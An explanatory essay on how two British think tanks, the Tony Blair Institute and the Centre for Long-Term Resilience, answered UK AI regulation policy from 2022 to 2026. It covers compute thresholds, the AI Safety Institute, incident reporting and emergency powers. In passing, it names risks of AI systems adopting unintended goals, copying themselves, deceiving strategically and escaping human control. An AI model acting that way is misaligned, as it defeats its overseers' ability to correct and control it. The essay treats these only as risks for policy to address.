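# The Tony Blair Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience on UK AI regulation

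## What the government proposed in 2023, and who answered it

The Tony Blair Institute (TBI) and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) are British think tanks that have pressed the UK government to do more about the most capable AI systems. Their main target was the government's white paper of March 2023, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It left AI to the regulators that already oversaw fields such as medicines, finance and broadcasting, and proposed no new law for the time being. Neither institute rejected this sector-led approach outright. Between 2022 and 2026 they asked for different additions to it, and their requests changed over time.

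Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are AI models trained on very large amounts of data and adaptable to many tasks. Frontier AI means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of the day, so the models it covers change as the technology improves. Compute is the processing power used to train or run a model. The AI Safety Institute (AISI) is the government body that tests frontier models. Ministers founded it in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025.

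### Five principles and no new law

Ministers published a first draft of the plan on 18 July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022) proposed regulating the uses of AI rather than the technology, through existing regulators, who were to concentrate on "high risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". More than 130 organisations and individuals replied, and many of them wanted stronger central coordination.

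Ministers kept the structure in the white paper of 29 March 2023 and set five principles for every sector: safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision. Each regulator would interpret these for its own field, using its existing powers. The white paper gave the example of a fictional recruitment firm whose software shortlists job applicants. The equality and data protection regulators would issue joint guidance telling such a firm how to check for bias and what to disclose, but applicants would gain no new legal right.

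At first the principles would have no legal force. Ministers expected to require regulators to have "due regard" to them later, "when parliamentary time allows". A regulator would then have to show that it had considered each principle, but could still conclude that its sector needed no action. Ministers said they would drop the planned duty if monitoring showed that regulators were managing without it.

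A team inside government would carry out the framework's central functions. It would keep a register of AI risks across the economy, scan for new ones and evaluate whether the framework was working. It would also support a "sandbox", a scheme in which regulators help firms bring new products to market. Ministers ruled out a new AI regulator but left open the possibility of handing the central functions to an independent body in the longer term.

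### The argument for leaving AI to the sectors

The government argues that the risk from AI depends on how it is used. A chatbot poses very different risks when it gives medical advice than when it summarises a long article. Software that looks for superficial scratches on machinery may be fairly harmless even within critical infrastructure, so a rule that treated all AI there as high risk would be too broad. A regulator that knows the field can distinguish these cases and consider what would be lost by not using AI, which may be considerable in a hospital or a heavy industrial plant. The government argues that a new cross-sector regulator would duplicate that expertise and probably conflict with it.

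Ministers also worried about legislating too early. They described AI by two traits, its adaptivity and its autonomy, because they expected precise legal definitions to go out of date. The arrival of ChatGPT between the 2022 paper and the white paper is decent evidence for their view, since a statute drafted in the summer of 2022 would have been written with other systems in mind. They also cited Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, who had warned in his review of digital regulation that rushed rules would stifle innovation. If evidence of a gap appeared, they argued, Parliament could pass a targeted measure. That reassurance is less convincing given that the "due regard" duty, a far smaller measure, had to wait for parliamentary time.

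Ministers also wanted to attract investment, and thought that lighter rules than the EU's would draw companies to Britain. The vast majority of digital technology businesses employ fewer than 50 people, and firms of that size often cannot afford both to comply with complicated rules and to build products. But ministers conceded that businesses had complained about the existing patchwork of law and that the lack of cross-cutting rules was creating uncertainty, so the need for investment was also, to some degree, a reason not to leave things as they were.

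The approach had supporters outside government. On 17 October 2023 three witnesses discussed it before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (*Large language models*, 2023). Katherine Holden of techUK, a trade association with around 1,000 members, called it proportionate. Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for data science and AI, thought its premises still held for large language models (LLMs), the foundation models that produce text. Both qualified their support. Holden said there were about 95 regulators and that some had not yet thought about AI at all. Ostmann said that their powers varied a great deal and that some could enforce nothing without going to court.

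Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, told the Communications and Digital Committee that regulating close to the point of use had many advantages but required a well-resourced set of regulators with no gaps between them, which his institute's research suggested Britain lacked. He added that many of the risks in a foundation model come from its developer's decisions, and that very few British regulators had the powers to reach that far up the supply chain, a structural problem that money would not fix.

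### What ministers wrote about the most powerful systems

The charge that the white paper underweighted those systems is partly fair, but the paper did give foundation models their own section, where the UK government described the problem Birtwistle raised some months later. It wrote that LLMs were "unlikely to be directly 'caught' within the remit of any single regulator" and that a defect in one could quickly affect every product built on it. Ministers nevertheless judged that specific regulatory action would be "premature" and chose to monitor the problem. They worried that holding developers responsible for whatever third parties did with a model would hamper innovation.

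Ministers left the questions of whether Britain had enough compute and access to data out of the framework. But they also suggested measuring the compute that developers use to train LLMs, arguing that governments can assess and govern compute much more easily than data or talent. The UK government wrote that one possibility was a law requiring developers to report any model above a set size. This was the closest ministers came in 2023 to a legal duty aimed at the developers of large models. The suggestion appeared as an example in a case study, where the government also warned that the measure would lose value if development became more open-source. The consultation included a question about it.

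The white paper was more explicit about remote but catastrophic risks than its reputation suggests. The central risk team was to monitor "'high impact but low probability' risks", and the examples given were existential risks from artificial general intelligence (AI that equals or exceeds people at most economically valuable work) and biosecurity risks from AI. This was a change from July 2022, when the government was impatient with hypothetical risks. But the same passage said that a pro-innovation approach means tolerating some risk. The white paper's six illustrative harms were deepfake pornography, dangerous advice from a chatbot, biased credit scoring, household devices that listen in, disinformation and cyber attacks. All are serious, but none is a catastrophe of the kind the risk team was supposed to track. The team would also have had no power to make developers disclose anything,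 and ministers did not plan to publish even a draft of the risk register for at least twelve months.

### The response of February 2024

Ministers had promised to answer the consultation within six months of the white paper. They took more than ten, and their position changed in the meantime. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces the change from May 2023, when the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to discuss existential risk. The government had already announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce to build up British capability. Sunak turned the taskforce towards safety under a new leader, the technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth, and it became AISI around the time of the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. Ritchie and colleagues, who write for the Centre for the Governance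 of AI, themselves want a regulator for the most advanced AI development.

The government's consultation, *AI regulation* (2023), drew 409 responses. The government replied on 6 February 2024 in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), which has the same title as the white paper. Ministers changed nothing of substance for the large majority of AI systems. The principles stayed non-statutory, and the "due regard" duty stayed under review. Ministers asked thirteen regulators and one government office to publish their plans for AI by 30 April. They also announced £10 million to help regulators build skills and tools, compared with the £100 million that AISI had. Split evenly among the 95 or so regulators Holden had counted, the £10 million would come to about £105,000 each.

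The argument about highly capable general-purpose systems was new. A single flaw in such a model can cause harm in several sectors at once, such as hospitals and recruitment. Existing rules mostly apply to the organisation that deploys an AI system, which may struggle to find or fix a fault in the underlying model. The UK government gave the example of a fictional accountancy firm that buys a recruitment tool built on a foreign company's foundation model. If the tool discriminates and a rejected candidate brings a claim, the firm will probably be liable. Ministers acknowledged that the developers of these models had the least clear legal responsibilities, while their systems presented some of the greatest potential risk.

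Leading companies had voluntarily published safety policies and pledged to give AISI priority access to their models. Ministers doubted that these commitments would last, since companies were competing hard to release more capable systems and their commercial incentives might not match the public good. They therefore sketched binding duties for a small number of developers, on matters such as transparency about training data, risk management and corporate governance. Whether a developer was covered would depend on both the compute used to train its model and tests of the model's capabilities in risky areas. The thresholds would change as the technology developed.

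All countries would need legislation eventually, ministers wrote, "once understanding of risk has matured". Before introducing any, they set themselves several tests:

- existing safeguards were no longer adequate, and officials had identified a targeted measure that would reduce the risk;
- ministers were not confident that all the relevant companies would carry out their voluntary commitments effectively;
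- existing legal powers could not deal with the problem;
- the new duties would reduce risk significantly without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

Each test is reasonable on its own, but together they are hard to meet. They came with no date or measurable trigger, and the government would judge whether they had been met. Much of the evidence would have to come from AISI, which the UK government described as "not a regulator" and which would not certify any system as safe. AISI saw the companies' models by agreement, so to find out whether a law was needed, ministers would rely on the cooperation of the firms it would bind.

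### The two institutes

Tony Blair, prime minister from 1997 to 2007, founded the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change in 2016. It is a not-for-profit organisation that publishes policy research and sends advisers to work with governments in many countries. In Britain it has argued for its views on AI largely through reports, the first of which Blair launched with William Hague, a former Conservative Party leader.

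CLTR is smaller and more specialised. It describes itself as an independent think tank, based in Whitehall, that works on "extreme risks" such as engineered pandemics and failures of powerful AI, and that offers officials "extra hands". It has sent the Cabinet Office six commentaries on draft risk assessments and has briefed Labour on how government should organise its risk management. Its co-founder and chief executive, Angus Mercer, was once head of external affairs at the Department for International Development, according to *Angus Mercer*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. CLTR was probably founded in 2019. An EA Forum entry gives its earlier name as Alpenglow, and Endole's company listing *Alpenglow Group Limited* gives 11 November 2019 as the incorporation date.

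The order in which the main documents appeared matters for reading them:

- **July 2022:** the government publishes its first policy paper on regulating AI.
- **February 2023:** TBI publishes the first of its reports called "A New National Purpose".
- **March 2023:** the independent Future of Compute Review reports on the computing power Britain needs, and the white paper follows on the 29th.
- **June 2023:** TBI publishes its "New National Purpose" report on AI, and the consultation closes on the 21st.
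- **February 2024:** the government responds to the consultation.

TBI's June 2023 report is best read as its answer to the white paper. Its February report came out before the white paper, so in that one TBI was at most responding to the government's ideas of July 2022.

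## The Centre for Long-Term Resilience: visibility first, then legal powers

CLTR first assessed the sector-led approach in 2022, when ministers had published only their draft plan. Its head of AI policy, Jess Whittlestone, in *Response to “Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI”*, accepted the main arguments ministers had made for regulating AI by context. But she saw four weaknesses:

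- regulators in different fields would meet many of the same problems, and without coordination their answers could be inconsistent;
- AI is hard to understand even within one sector, so regulators would need training and outside expertise;
- some harms would fit no regulator's remit, for instance those from AI in dual-use research, meaning science that can serve both peaceful and harmful ends;
- the rules might not keep up with systems that were becoming more capable and more general-purpose.

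Whittlestone counted keeping pace with AI among the biggest problems, but she asked for little to solve it. She wanted a central body to build the means to monitor AI's inputs and progress, officials to look into foresight methods, and the coming white paper to consider what foundation models meant for a context-based regime. None of these three requests put a duty on a company, and she did not insist on a single new body to fill the gaps. Money and coordination could fix inconsistency and a shortage of skills, but they could do much less about a harm that no regulator had the power to address. CLTR's later demands grew mostly out of that problem.

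### The reply to the white paper

By the time CLTR answered the 2023 consultation, it thought parts of the white paper were already at risk of going out of date. Its *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* (the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology) sorted the risks of AI by when they arise. During development, a model may acquire dangerous capabilities and even adopt goals its user never specified. As models proliferate, malicious people can get access to them if nothing restricts their use. During deployment, a careless operator can cause a catastrophic accident or damage critical infrastructure. The last category was slower effects on society as a whole, including lost jobs, geopolitical tension and weaker democracies.

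This sorting shows where CLTR and the government differed. A sector regulator mostly acts when a model is deployed. It can tell a hospital not to use the model, but by then the developer has trained and perhaps released it.

CLTR wanted policy to give the government visibility of how companies build and use AI, turn what it learned into best practice, and then reward or enforce that practice. Its three recommendations differed in how binding they were. CLTR thought technical standards and guidelines were needed now and should be "required of all foundation model developers, deployers, and users". It also wanted ministers to lay the groundwork for separate regulation of frontier models. The information-sharing scheme, by contrast, would be a voluntary pilot in which leading AI companies told the government about their tests of models' capabilities and their use of compute. In its remaining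 recommendation, CLTR endorsed the government's planned central risk team and wanted it to follow the "three lines of defence" model, which separates the people who manage a risk from those who oversee them and from the auditors who check both.

So visibility, the first aim CLTR listed, was the part it left to companies' goodwill. A voluntary pilot had the practical advantage that it could begin without an Act of Parliament. But the companies most willing to join such a scheme are probably not the ones officials most need to hear from. That August, CLTR also published a guide for policymakers, *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (2023), with CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute.

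### How compute oversight would work

The pilot covered compute because CLTR had been making the case for monitoring it since the previous year. In *Future of compute review*, their evidence to the review of that name, Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues (2022) asked the reviewers to consider how government might monitor and govern the use of computing power, as well as how much Britain needed. Two of the five authors worked for Anthropic. The reviewers later acknowledged that compute-intensive AI posed "novel risks", but only in a short paragraph with no recommendation.

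*Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* called the review a missed opportunity. Whittlestone wrote it for CLTR with Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Lennart Heim and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and Girish Sastry of OpenAI. Like the white paper, it argued that compute is easier to govern than a developer's other inputs. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and talented people can change employer. Chips are physical objects that officials can count. They are hard to duplicate, and few places supply or use them in very large numbers. Only a handful of organisations can train a frontier model, so rules triggered by very large amounts of compute would affect almost no one else.

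They proposed four measures, which between them cover the main ways of getting hold of computing power:

1. **Public compute.** The review had recommended a UK AI Research Resource, a shared national computing facility. Researchers who wanted more of its capacity would have to meet more conditions, such as demonstrating responsible use or submitting their systems to outside review.
2. **Companies' own training runs.** A company would have to report any run above a very high threshold. Only "possibly in the future" would it need a licence. A voluntary pilot could come first.
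3. **Rented compute.** Firms that rent out very large amounts of compute for AI would have to know who their customers were, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. They might check names against blacklists, or investigate whether a customer would use the machines to abuse human rights.
4. **Academic access.** The national facility would also give university researchers a connection to companies' finished frontier models, so that people outside the companies could scrutinise them without the cost of training their own.

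In 2023 CLTR and its co-authors wanted reports of large runs, and mentioned licences only as a possible later step. With a report, officials would know that a run was happening but have no power to stop it. With a licence, the developer would need permission, which officials could refuse or grant with conditions.

### What a threshold catches, and what it misses

Suppose a company trains a model on 25,000 chips, each able to perform 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so assume that they achieve 35% of that speed. The run lasts 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. The total is:

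25,000 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations

That is about twice the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" and places extra duties on its developer. It is about a fifth of the 10²⁶ at which President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the US government, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The same chips would reach the EU threshold after about 42 days and the American one after about 14 months.

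The calculation also shows why the authors wanted both company reports and customer checks. A firm that rents out the chips knows how many there are and how long the customer has them, so it can work out that the run cannot exceed about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the total at full speed. But it may not know the utilisation, which the developer is best placed to know. At 16% utilisation instead of 35%, this run would fall just under the EU threshold.

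Critics object that the total amount of computing that went into a model is a poor guide to what the model can do. While the EU was negotiating its AI law, Google warned in a lobbying document, *non paper AIA tiered approach* (2023), that tiers based on compute, data, size or user numbers would "fail to identify risk and create loopholes". Google had an interest in the outcome because such tiers would apply to it, but the objection is a good one. A fairly small model trained on biological data could be more dangerous than a huge one that mostly drafts emails. CLTR came to accept part of this objection, and by 2024 it was asking ministers whether "narrow" models in fields such as biotechnology also needed closer scrutiny.

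A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. In its evidence to the compute review, GovAI estimated that training compute for notable systems was doubling every six months. At that rate, a developer goes from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations in about 20 months, and a threshold meant for a few frontier models soon catches many that have fallen behind the frontier. Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of capability with less compute, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. Developers can also improve a trained model's results by using more compute for each answer, which a training threshold does not count.

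These objections matter more if crossing the threshold requires a licence than if it requires only a report. Reporting a harmless model takes its developer some paperwork, and officials can use the report to decide where to look more closely. Requiring a licence for the same model could delay a useful product for months. Either rule would miss a dangerous model below the threshold, which is a reason to use compute as a first filter and test capabilities as well. British ministers suggested combining the two in February 2024.

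Legislators were still using compute thresholds in 2026. Under the FRONTIER bill in the US Congress, a developer that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations would have to produce transparency and incident reports, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. But *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that governments and US states still disagreed about key definitions and whom the rules should cover.

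### From a right of access to emergency powers

CLTR's tone changed in February 2024, when the government published its consultation response. *The UK is heading in the right direction on AI regulation*, by Whittlestone, Shaffer Shane and Robinson, called for the voluntary arrangements to become law. AISI would have a statutory right of access to frontier companies' models. The companies would have to report training runs above a threshold, send regular updates on how they assessed risk, and be more open with the public. The paper did not set the threshold or define "frontier". It asked ministers to publish their thinking on scope so that outside experts could respond, and to set out a process for adjusting the thresholds as AI changed.

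Whittlestone and colleagues mainly argued that voluntary agreements might break down, and that even while they lasted, the government would be too deferential to the companies it depended on. Ministers had admitted to similar doubts but disagreed about timing. Whittlestone and colleagues expected binding rules to take several years even if work began at once, and thought most of the government's open questions would never have complete answers. They called its conditions for legislating "extremely broadly defined" and asked for deadlines. They suggested that in the meantime ministers could explore using secondary legislation, the rules that ministers make under existing Acts, much as the US had used an old defence law to demand reports from developers.

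They were less sure about competition. Rules for frontier systems, especially on how companies release them, could make it harder for new firms to challenge the largest ones. They saw "genuine tradeoffs" and offered no solution beyond asking ministers to say how they and the competition regulator would handle the problem.

CLTR's next proposal was milder. It published a paper on incident reporting before the July 2024 general election and, according to Verdict, hoped the next government would take up the idea. Aviation and medicine already have systems for collecting and investigating failures. In *AI incident reporting*, Shaffer Shane wrote that news outlets had recorded more than 10,000 AI safety incidents since 2014, but that DSIT had no central, up-to-date picture of them. He worried that officials would learn about new kinds of harm from the news, such as an AI agent misbehaving or a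 faulty system wrongly cutting off someone's benefits.

This kind of reporting system covers failures regardless of how much compute went into the model, so it can pick up problems in small or old models that a compute threshold would miss. Shaffer Shane's immediate requests were administrative. Public bodies would report failures in their own AI, regulators and experts would identify the worst gaps, and DSIT would build a team to investigate incidents, perhaps with a pilot database. DSIT would hold the information, but none of these steps would have forced private companies to supply any.

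That changed on 30 September 2025, when CLTR published 34 proposals for the AI bill that the Labour government had long delayed. CLTR now wanted a legal duty on AI companies to report serious incidents, and emergency powers for the government. *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a summary by Gevao published by the law firm Burges Salmon, lists these as powers to obtain information from AI companies, direct what they do and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. An acute incident would trigger the powers, and TIME gave the examples of disruption to critical infrastructure and a terrorist attack. Shaffer Shane told the magazine that ministers would otherwise have to rely on laws 20 or 50 years old, and might find that using them had no effect.

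These were the strongest powers CLTR had yet asked for, but it now expected less from prevention. Shaffer Shane said that planning for emergencies meant accepting "more dangerous models more widely deployed than you would ideally want". TIME presented the plan as a way to prepare for AI's consequences without regulating the models themselves, when the Trump administration was hostile to rules like the EU's. TIME slightly overstated the shift, because CLTR still wanted the government to have information about threats from frontier models, and companies to manage known risks proportionately. Even so, the government could probably use an emergency order to make a company switch off its chatbot in Britain, but it could not recall a model that thousands of people had by then downloaded.

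In early 2026 CLTR turned to loss of control, meaning AI systems that act outside human direction and that people cannot easily correct or stop. The 2023 submission had already listed models that adopt goals of their own under the risks of development. On 2 February 2026 CLTR described a prototype "observatory" for detecting loss of control in real use. *How the UK Government can govern the risk of loss of control* followed on 3 February, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI*, a saved copy of CLTR's AI page. Later that month the government was asked in a parliamentary question how it coordinated its preparations for loss of control. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied on 5 March that many experts took the possibility seriously, and he pointed to research at AISI (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

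Parliament has not yet given the government most of what CLTR wanted. In November 2026 MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's AI safety framework in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Three closely match CLTR's demands: AISI has no legal right of access to models, companies have no general duty to report AI incidents, and ministers have no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. The government had taken a small step in October by proposing an amendment to a cyber security bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products, as Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*.

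### The minister's endorsement and CLTR's ties to government

On 6 February 2024 Michelle Donelan (2024), then the science and technology secretary, told Parliament that companies and leading AI safety experts had "welcomed and endorsed" the government's approach, and she named CLTR among the supporters. CLTR wrote that week that it "broadly" supported the approach, and it praised the £10 million for regulators and the government's acceptance that binding rules would be needed. But it also wrote that it was concerned the government was "moving too slowly". Donelan left that out, and her own statement warned against legislating too soon. She was right that CLTR liked the structure of the policy, but CLTR disagreed with her about when to start on a law, which was the main open question.

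The endorsement was also less independent than it sounded. For some months Whittlestone had spent one day a week on secondment to Donelan's department, advising the teams working on AI regulation. On 24 January CLTR had helped the department bring together academics and civil society groups to advise Donelan on the updated policy. Donelan also named GovAI as a supporter, and GovAI's *Jess Whittlestone* lists Whittlestone as an affiliate.

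CLTR, a non-profit company, itself disclosed the secondment and the January meeting in an appendix to its comment that week. A copy of its home page kept by Longterm Wiki lists "facilitating expert placements into government" among CLTR's activities.

Critics of these ties could argue that an institute working inside a department will go easy on its ministers. CLTR's February 2024 comment is some evidence against that, since it criticised the government's pace while the secondment was under way, although the praise came first.

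CLTR's links to industry raise a different concern. Anthropic employees helped write the 2022 compute evidence and an OpenAI employee signed the 2023 response, so people at companies that the rules would cover helped to design them. Such companies could easily accept the early proposals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that governments should have "insight about training runs above a certain scale", and the joint response quoted him in support. The later demands are harder to explain as a favour to the big developers, who would have to open their models to AISI by law and obey government orders in an emergency.

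## The Tony Blair Institute: a state laboratory first, a regulator later

CLTR began by asking how the government could find out what AI companies were doing. TBI doubted that officials would understand the information they found, so in 2023 its main proposal was a national laboratory.

The idea grew out of a broader argument about the state, which Tony Blair and William Hague made in February 2023 in the first "New National Purpose" report, *Innovation Can Power the Future of Britain*, on science and technology as a whole. They wanted a "strategic state" that would put technology at the centre of its spending, advice and public services. The June report on AI, *A New National Purpose* (Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues, 2023), repeated several of the earlier complaints: Britain underinvested in science, prime ministers had too few technical advisers close at hand, and the Advanced Research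 and Invention Agency (ARIA), a new public funder of ambitious research, had far too small a budget.

### Why TBI wanted a laboratory

Macon-Cooney and colleagues wrote that most of the leading developers had behaved responsibly so far, but that the government could not plan on them always doing so. They argued that competition leads companies to give safety lower priority, and that a company controlling advanced AI might become more powerful than any private organisation in history, and perhaps more powerful than the state. In their view, a government also cannot regulate a technology well if it can neither understand it nor predict where it is going.

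TBI's evidence was strongest for the last of these reasons. Official advisers had overlooked the transformer, the design underlying LLMs, and LLMs themselves until ChatGPT made headlines. The other two reasons were predictions, although ministers accepted much of the prediction about competition in February 2024, when they doubted that voluntary promises would last.

To remedy officials' ignorance, TBI wanted ministers to dissolve their AI Council, an advisory body, and give priority to advice from the leading technology companies, whose staff would also work in government for a year at a time. Relying on these companies for advice is a problem if they might one day overpower the state. TBI saw the risk and asked for a code of conduct for the placements, but not an "onerous" one. In the longer run it wanted the state to have its own researchers, whose advice would be free of conflicts of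 interest.

### Sentinel

TBI gave the laboratory the placeholder name Sentinel. It would take over from the AI side of the Alan Turing Institute, which Macon-Cooney and colleagues thought had failed to keep Britain at the cutting edge, and it would have three objectives:

1. Work out how to test, interpret and contain advanced AI systems, and devise ways of regulating them at the same time. Researchers would keep some tests secret, so that nobody could train a future model on them.
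2. Keep Britain and its partners close to the frontier of AI, and advise them on it. Sentinel might, for instance, judge whether superintelligent systems were likely within two years and help to coordinate a slowdown.
3. Support other kinds of AI besides LLMs, especially algorithms that people can interpret and control more easily. Companies were putting their money into whatever they could sell most effectively, and TBI feared that safer designs would go unexplored.

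Sentinel's researchers were supposed to study frontier AI without advancing it, unless they also improved safety. This would be hard, because people who probe a model for hidden abilities often learn how to bring them out, and because TBI hoped that the new algorithms would match the abilities of LLMs once scaled up.

TBI also set four "red lines" and thought Sentinel would probably fail if ministers crossed them. The laboratory needed enough money to work at the cutting edge, and the same freedom as ARIA to hire people and make deals with companies. It also needed a technical expert in charge, such as the head of a frontier company's laboratory, and security tight enough to keep dangerous models from leaking or escaping control. TBI said that having no laboratory would be better than having one too small to matter globally. It used DeepMind as its benchmark, which had spent about £1 billion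 a year before merging with Google's other AI researchers. The government's Foundation Model Taskforce had £100 million, a tenth of that amount, and this was a single allocation rather than an annual budget.

Much of the case for Sentinel rested on the slogan "regulation is research; research is regulation". Aviation regulators can rely on well-understood physics, but no comparable theory predicts what a new AI model will be able to do, and people keep discovering abilities in models that companies have already released. So a rule that forbids a model to help with chemical weapons has little effect until somebody invents a reliable test for it, and the results may show that the rule needs rewriting. TBI therefore wanted the people writing rules and running experiments to work in one programme.

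The argument is good for rules about what models can do. It is weaker for simpler duties, since a company needs no new science of testing to tell officials that it has started a very large training run. TBI partly conceded this when it wrote that the UK could not wait for the research before it began to regulate.

TBI hoped that Sentinel would become the "brain" of both a British and an international regulator. It compared the international body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries use nuclear material peacefully. Britain would start the laboratory alone and invite allies to join, and within five years Sentinel itself would be regulating AI internationally. But Sentinel would have started without the kind of signed treaties that the atomic agency's inspectors work under.

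### What companies would have had to do

The report's demands varied a great deal in legal force. The table sorts the main ones.

| Legal force | What TBI proposed in June 2023 |
|---|---|
| Required in Britain | AI companies label the deepfakes they produce; social media platforms remove unlabelled ones or pay fines |
| Expected, with no law specified | Firms that rent out very large amounts of compute check who their customers are |
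| "Required or encouraged" | AI developers report training runs above a compute threshold |
| Voluntary at first | Companies pledge to give Sentinel the code and other details of their models |
| Dependent on international agreement | Companies must open their models to Sentinel; large AI companies must join it; countries ban the most dangerous capabilities |

The clearest legal duties on AI companies in Britain thus concerned deepfakes, a real problem but a small one compared with the loss of state power that TBI had warned about. TBI did not propose requiring a licence to train or release a model. At most, it suggested that companies put their most capable models through Sentinel's tests before supplying them to participating governments. It listed AI that can copy itself, strategic deception and the use of AI to make biological weapons as possible subjects of international bans. It even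 thought that highly capable agents, AI systems that act on their own, might prove too dangerous to develop.

TBI could defend this pattern on practical grounds, since most frontier developers were American and a ban in one country would do little about a model available from another. But those grounds do not explain why TBI left open whether companies should be "required or encouraged" to report their largest training runs, which Parliament could have decided alone.

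At home, Macon-Cooney and colleagues wanted Britain to be "relatively less regulated" than its rivals. Britain would broadly follow American standards at first and diverge from the EU's, while British companies that wanted to export could volunteer for assessment against EU rules. A new AI regulator would come only "in the medium term", alongside Sentinel, and TBI gave no date for it. TBI agreed with the white paper that light rules would attract companies, but disagreed with ministers' decision to rule out a new regulator.

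### The compute measures TBI borrowed and added

TBI openly took much of its compute policy from CLTR. It credited CLTR with the idea that researchers should meet stricter conditions to use more of the national computing facility, and it quoted the response by CLTR and its co-authors on customer checks. It also shared their complaint that the Future of Compute Review had paid too little attention to governance. It thanked Jess Whittlestone, among others.

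But TBI left out the licences for large training runs that CLTR and its co-authors had mentioned as a future possibility. It was more specific about the reporting threshold, suggesting the compute used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. It also wanted reports from firms whose machines run finished models for customers on a large scale, which would have covered computing that a training threshold misses.

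TBI's largest addition was computing capacity. The government's review had recommended 3,000 AI accelerators, which are specialised chips, for the national research facility. Macon-Cooney and colleagues wanted 30,000. They estimated that 3,000 was a tenth of what OpenAI had used to train one model, so even 30,000 would have given all of Britain's public researchers together only as many as OpenAI had used for that model. They also wanted an exascale supercomputer, one that performs at least a billion billion operations a second, within a year instead of by 2026.

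### Sentinel and the institute that ministers built

AISI looks like a smaller version of Sentinel. According to the OECD, its core work includes testing frontier models before and after release, which matches part of Sentinel's first objective. But TBI cannot take most of the credit for AISI, because the taskforce that became AISI already existed when the June report appeared, and Rishi Sunak had started to turn towards safety in May.

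By 2024 the government had allocated AISI £400 million until the end of the decade, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024). Spread evenly over six years, that is about £67 million a year, or one-fifteenth of the £1 billion DeepMind had been spending. DeepMind was probably the wrong comparison, because it needed that money to build models as well as study them, while AISI mainly tests models built by others. By the standard of 2023, AISI's budget was perhaps too small to be worthwhile, but in 2024 TBI itself described AISI as a "linchpin" of British leadership in AI safety and the best-funded institute of its kind.

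AISI's powers resemble those of Sentinel in its voluntary first stage, since it can still access models only if the companies agree. TBI had imagined that access might become compulsory once other countries agreed. Several countries have copied AISI, but no international body for this purpose has formed around it.

AISI, which developed inside a government department, also lacks the independence TBI wanted for Sentinel. TBI proposed giving Sentinel freedoms modelled on ARIA's, by Act of Parliament if necessary. The campaign group ControlAI pointed out that the government had promised to put AISI on a statutory footing, and wanted ministers to go further and make it a regulator, which TBI was by then advising against.

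### The joint paper of September 2024

After Labour won the July 2024 election and began to draft an AI bill, TBI convened people from universities, companies and research institutes to advise on it. The resulting paper, by Jakob Mökander of TBI and five co-authors, backed the sector-led approach and asked for much more money and expertise for existing regulators, which had received £10 million, a fortieth of AISI's allocation. TBI had spent 2023 asking for a better-funded laboratory.

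The Tony Blair Institute and its co-authors thought that any narrow bill on frontier AI should require well-resourced developers to manage risks and report on them. Smaller developers would be exempt at first. AISI would become an independent statutory body, free to study models and develop standards for testing them, while other organisations did most of the routine checking. AISI would have no enforcement powers, because companies might stop cooperating with an institute that could punish them.

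The institute wanted to keep compute thresholds out of the Act. It expected officials to need a combination of measures, such as compute and training cost, and to keep updating it, which is easier if Parliament has not fixed the numbers in law. It said a regulator for frontier AI "may eventually be needed". It suggested that, until then, ministers could have temporary powers to penalise companies that broke the rules, using evidence from AISI.

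This arrangement only partly protects the trust it was supposed to preserve. A company that knows AISI's findings can lead to a fine has a reason to be guarded with AISI, even if another body issues the fine. The arrangement was also a retreat from TBI's 2023 proposal, in which Sentinel would be the regulator's brain and one programme would cover both research and regulation. TBI now wanted a clear distance between the two.

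The paper is more sharply inconsistent on whether to regulate AI models. In one chapter the Tony Blair Institute and its co-authors called for binding duties on the developers of frontier models. In another they described the lack of similar American rules as a reason for "not regulating AI models at this stage but focusing on their use". On a plain reading the two statements conflict, because a duty to assess and report on a frontier model applies to its developer whatever customers do with it.

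More charitably, they may have meant that Britain should not yet block models or dictate their design, but could still require developers to follow set procedures and disclose what their models can do. They did suggest starting with such duties, and they doubted that restricting a model in Britain alone would make anyone much safer. But they also listed delays to a model's release among the possible penalties, and asked elsewhere what binding requirements, "if any", developers should face. The most likely explanation is that a large group compromised and left some inconsistencies in the text.

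TBI's notes support that explanation, since they state that neither co-authors nor contributors necessarily endorsed every point. The contributors included Ben Robinson of CLTR, Markus Anderljung of GovAI, and people from Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. So the paper is poor evidence of CLTR's own views. That February, CLTR had called for a statutory right of access to frontier models, whereas the joint paper left officials and experts to settle the question of access later and warned against asking companies for too much.

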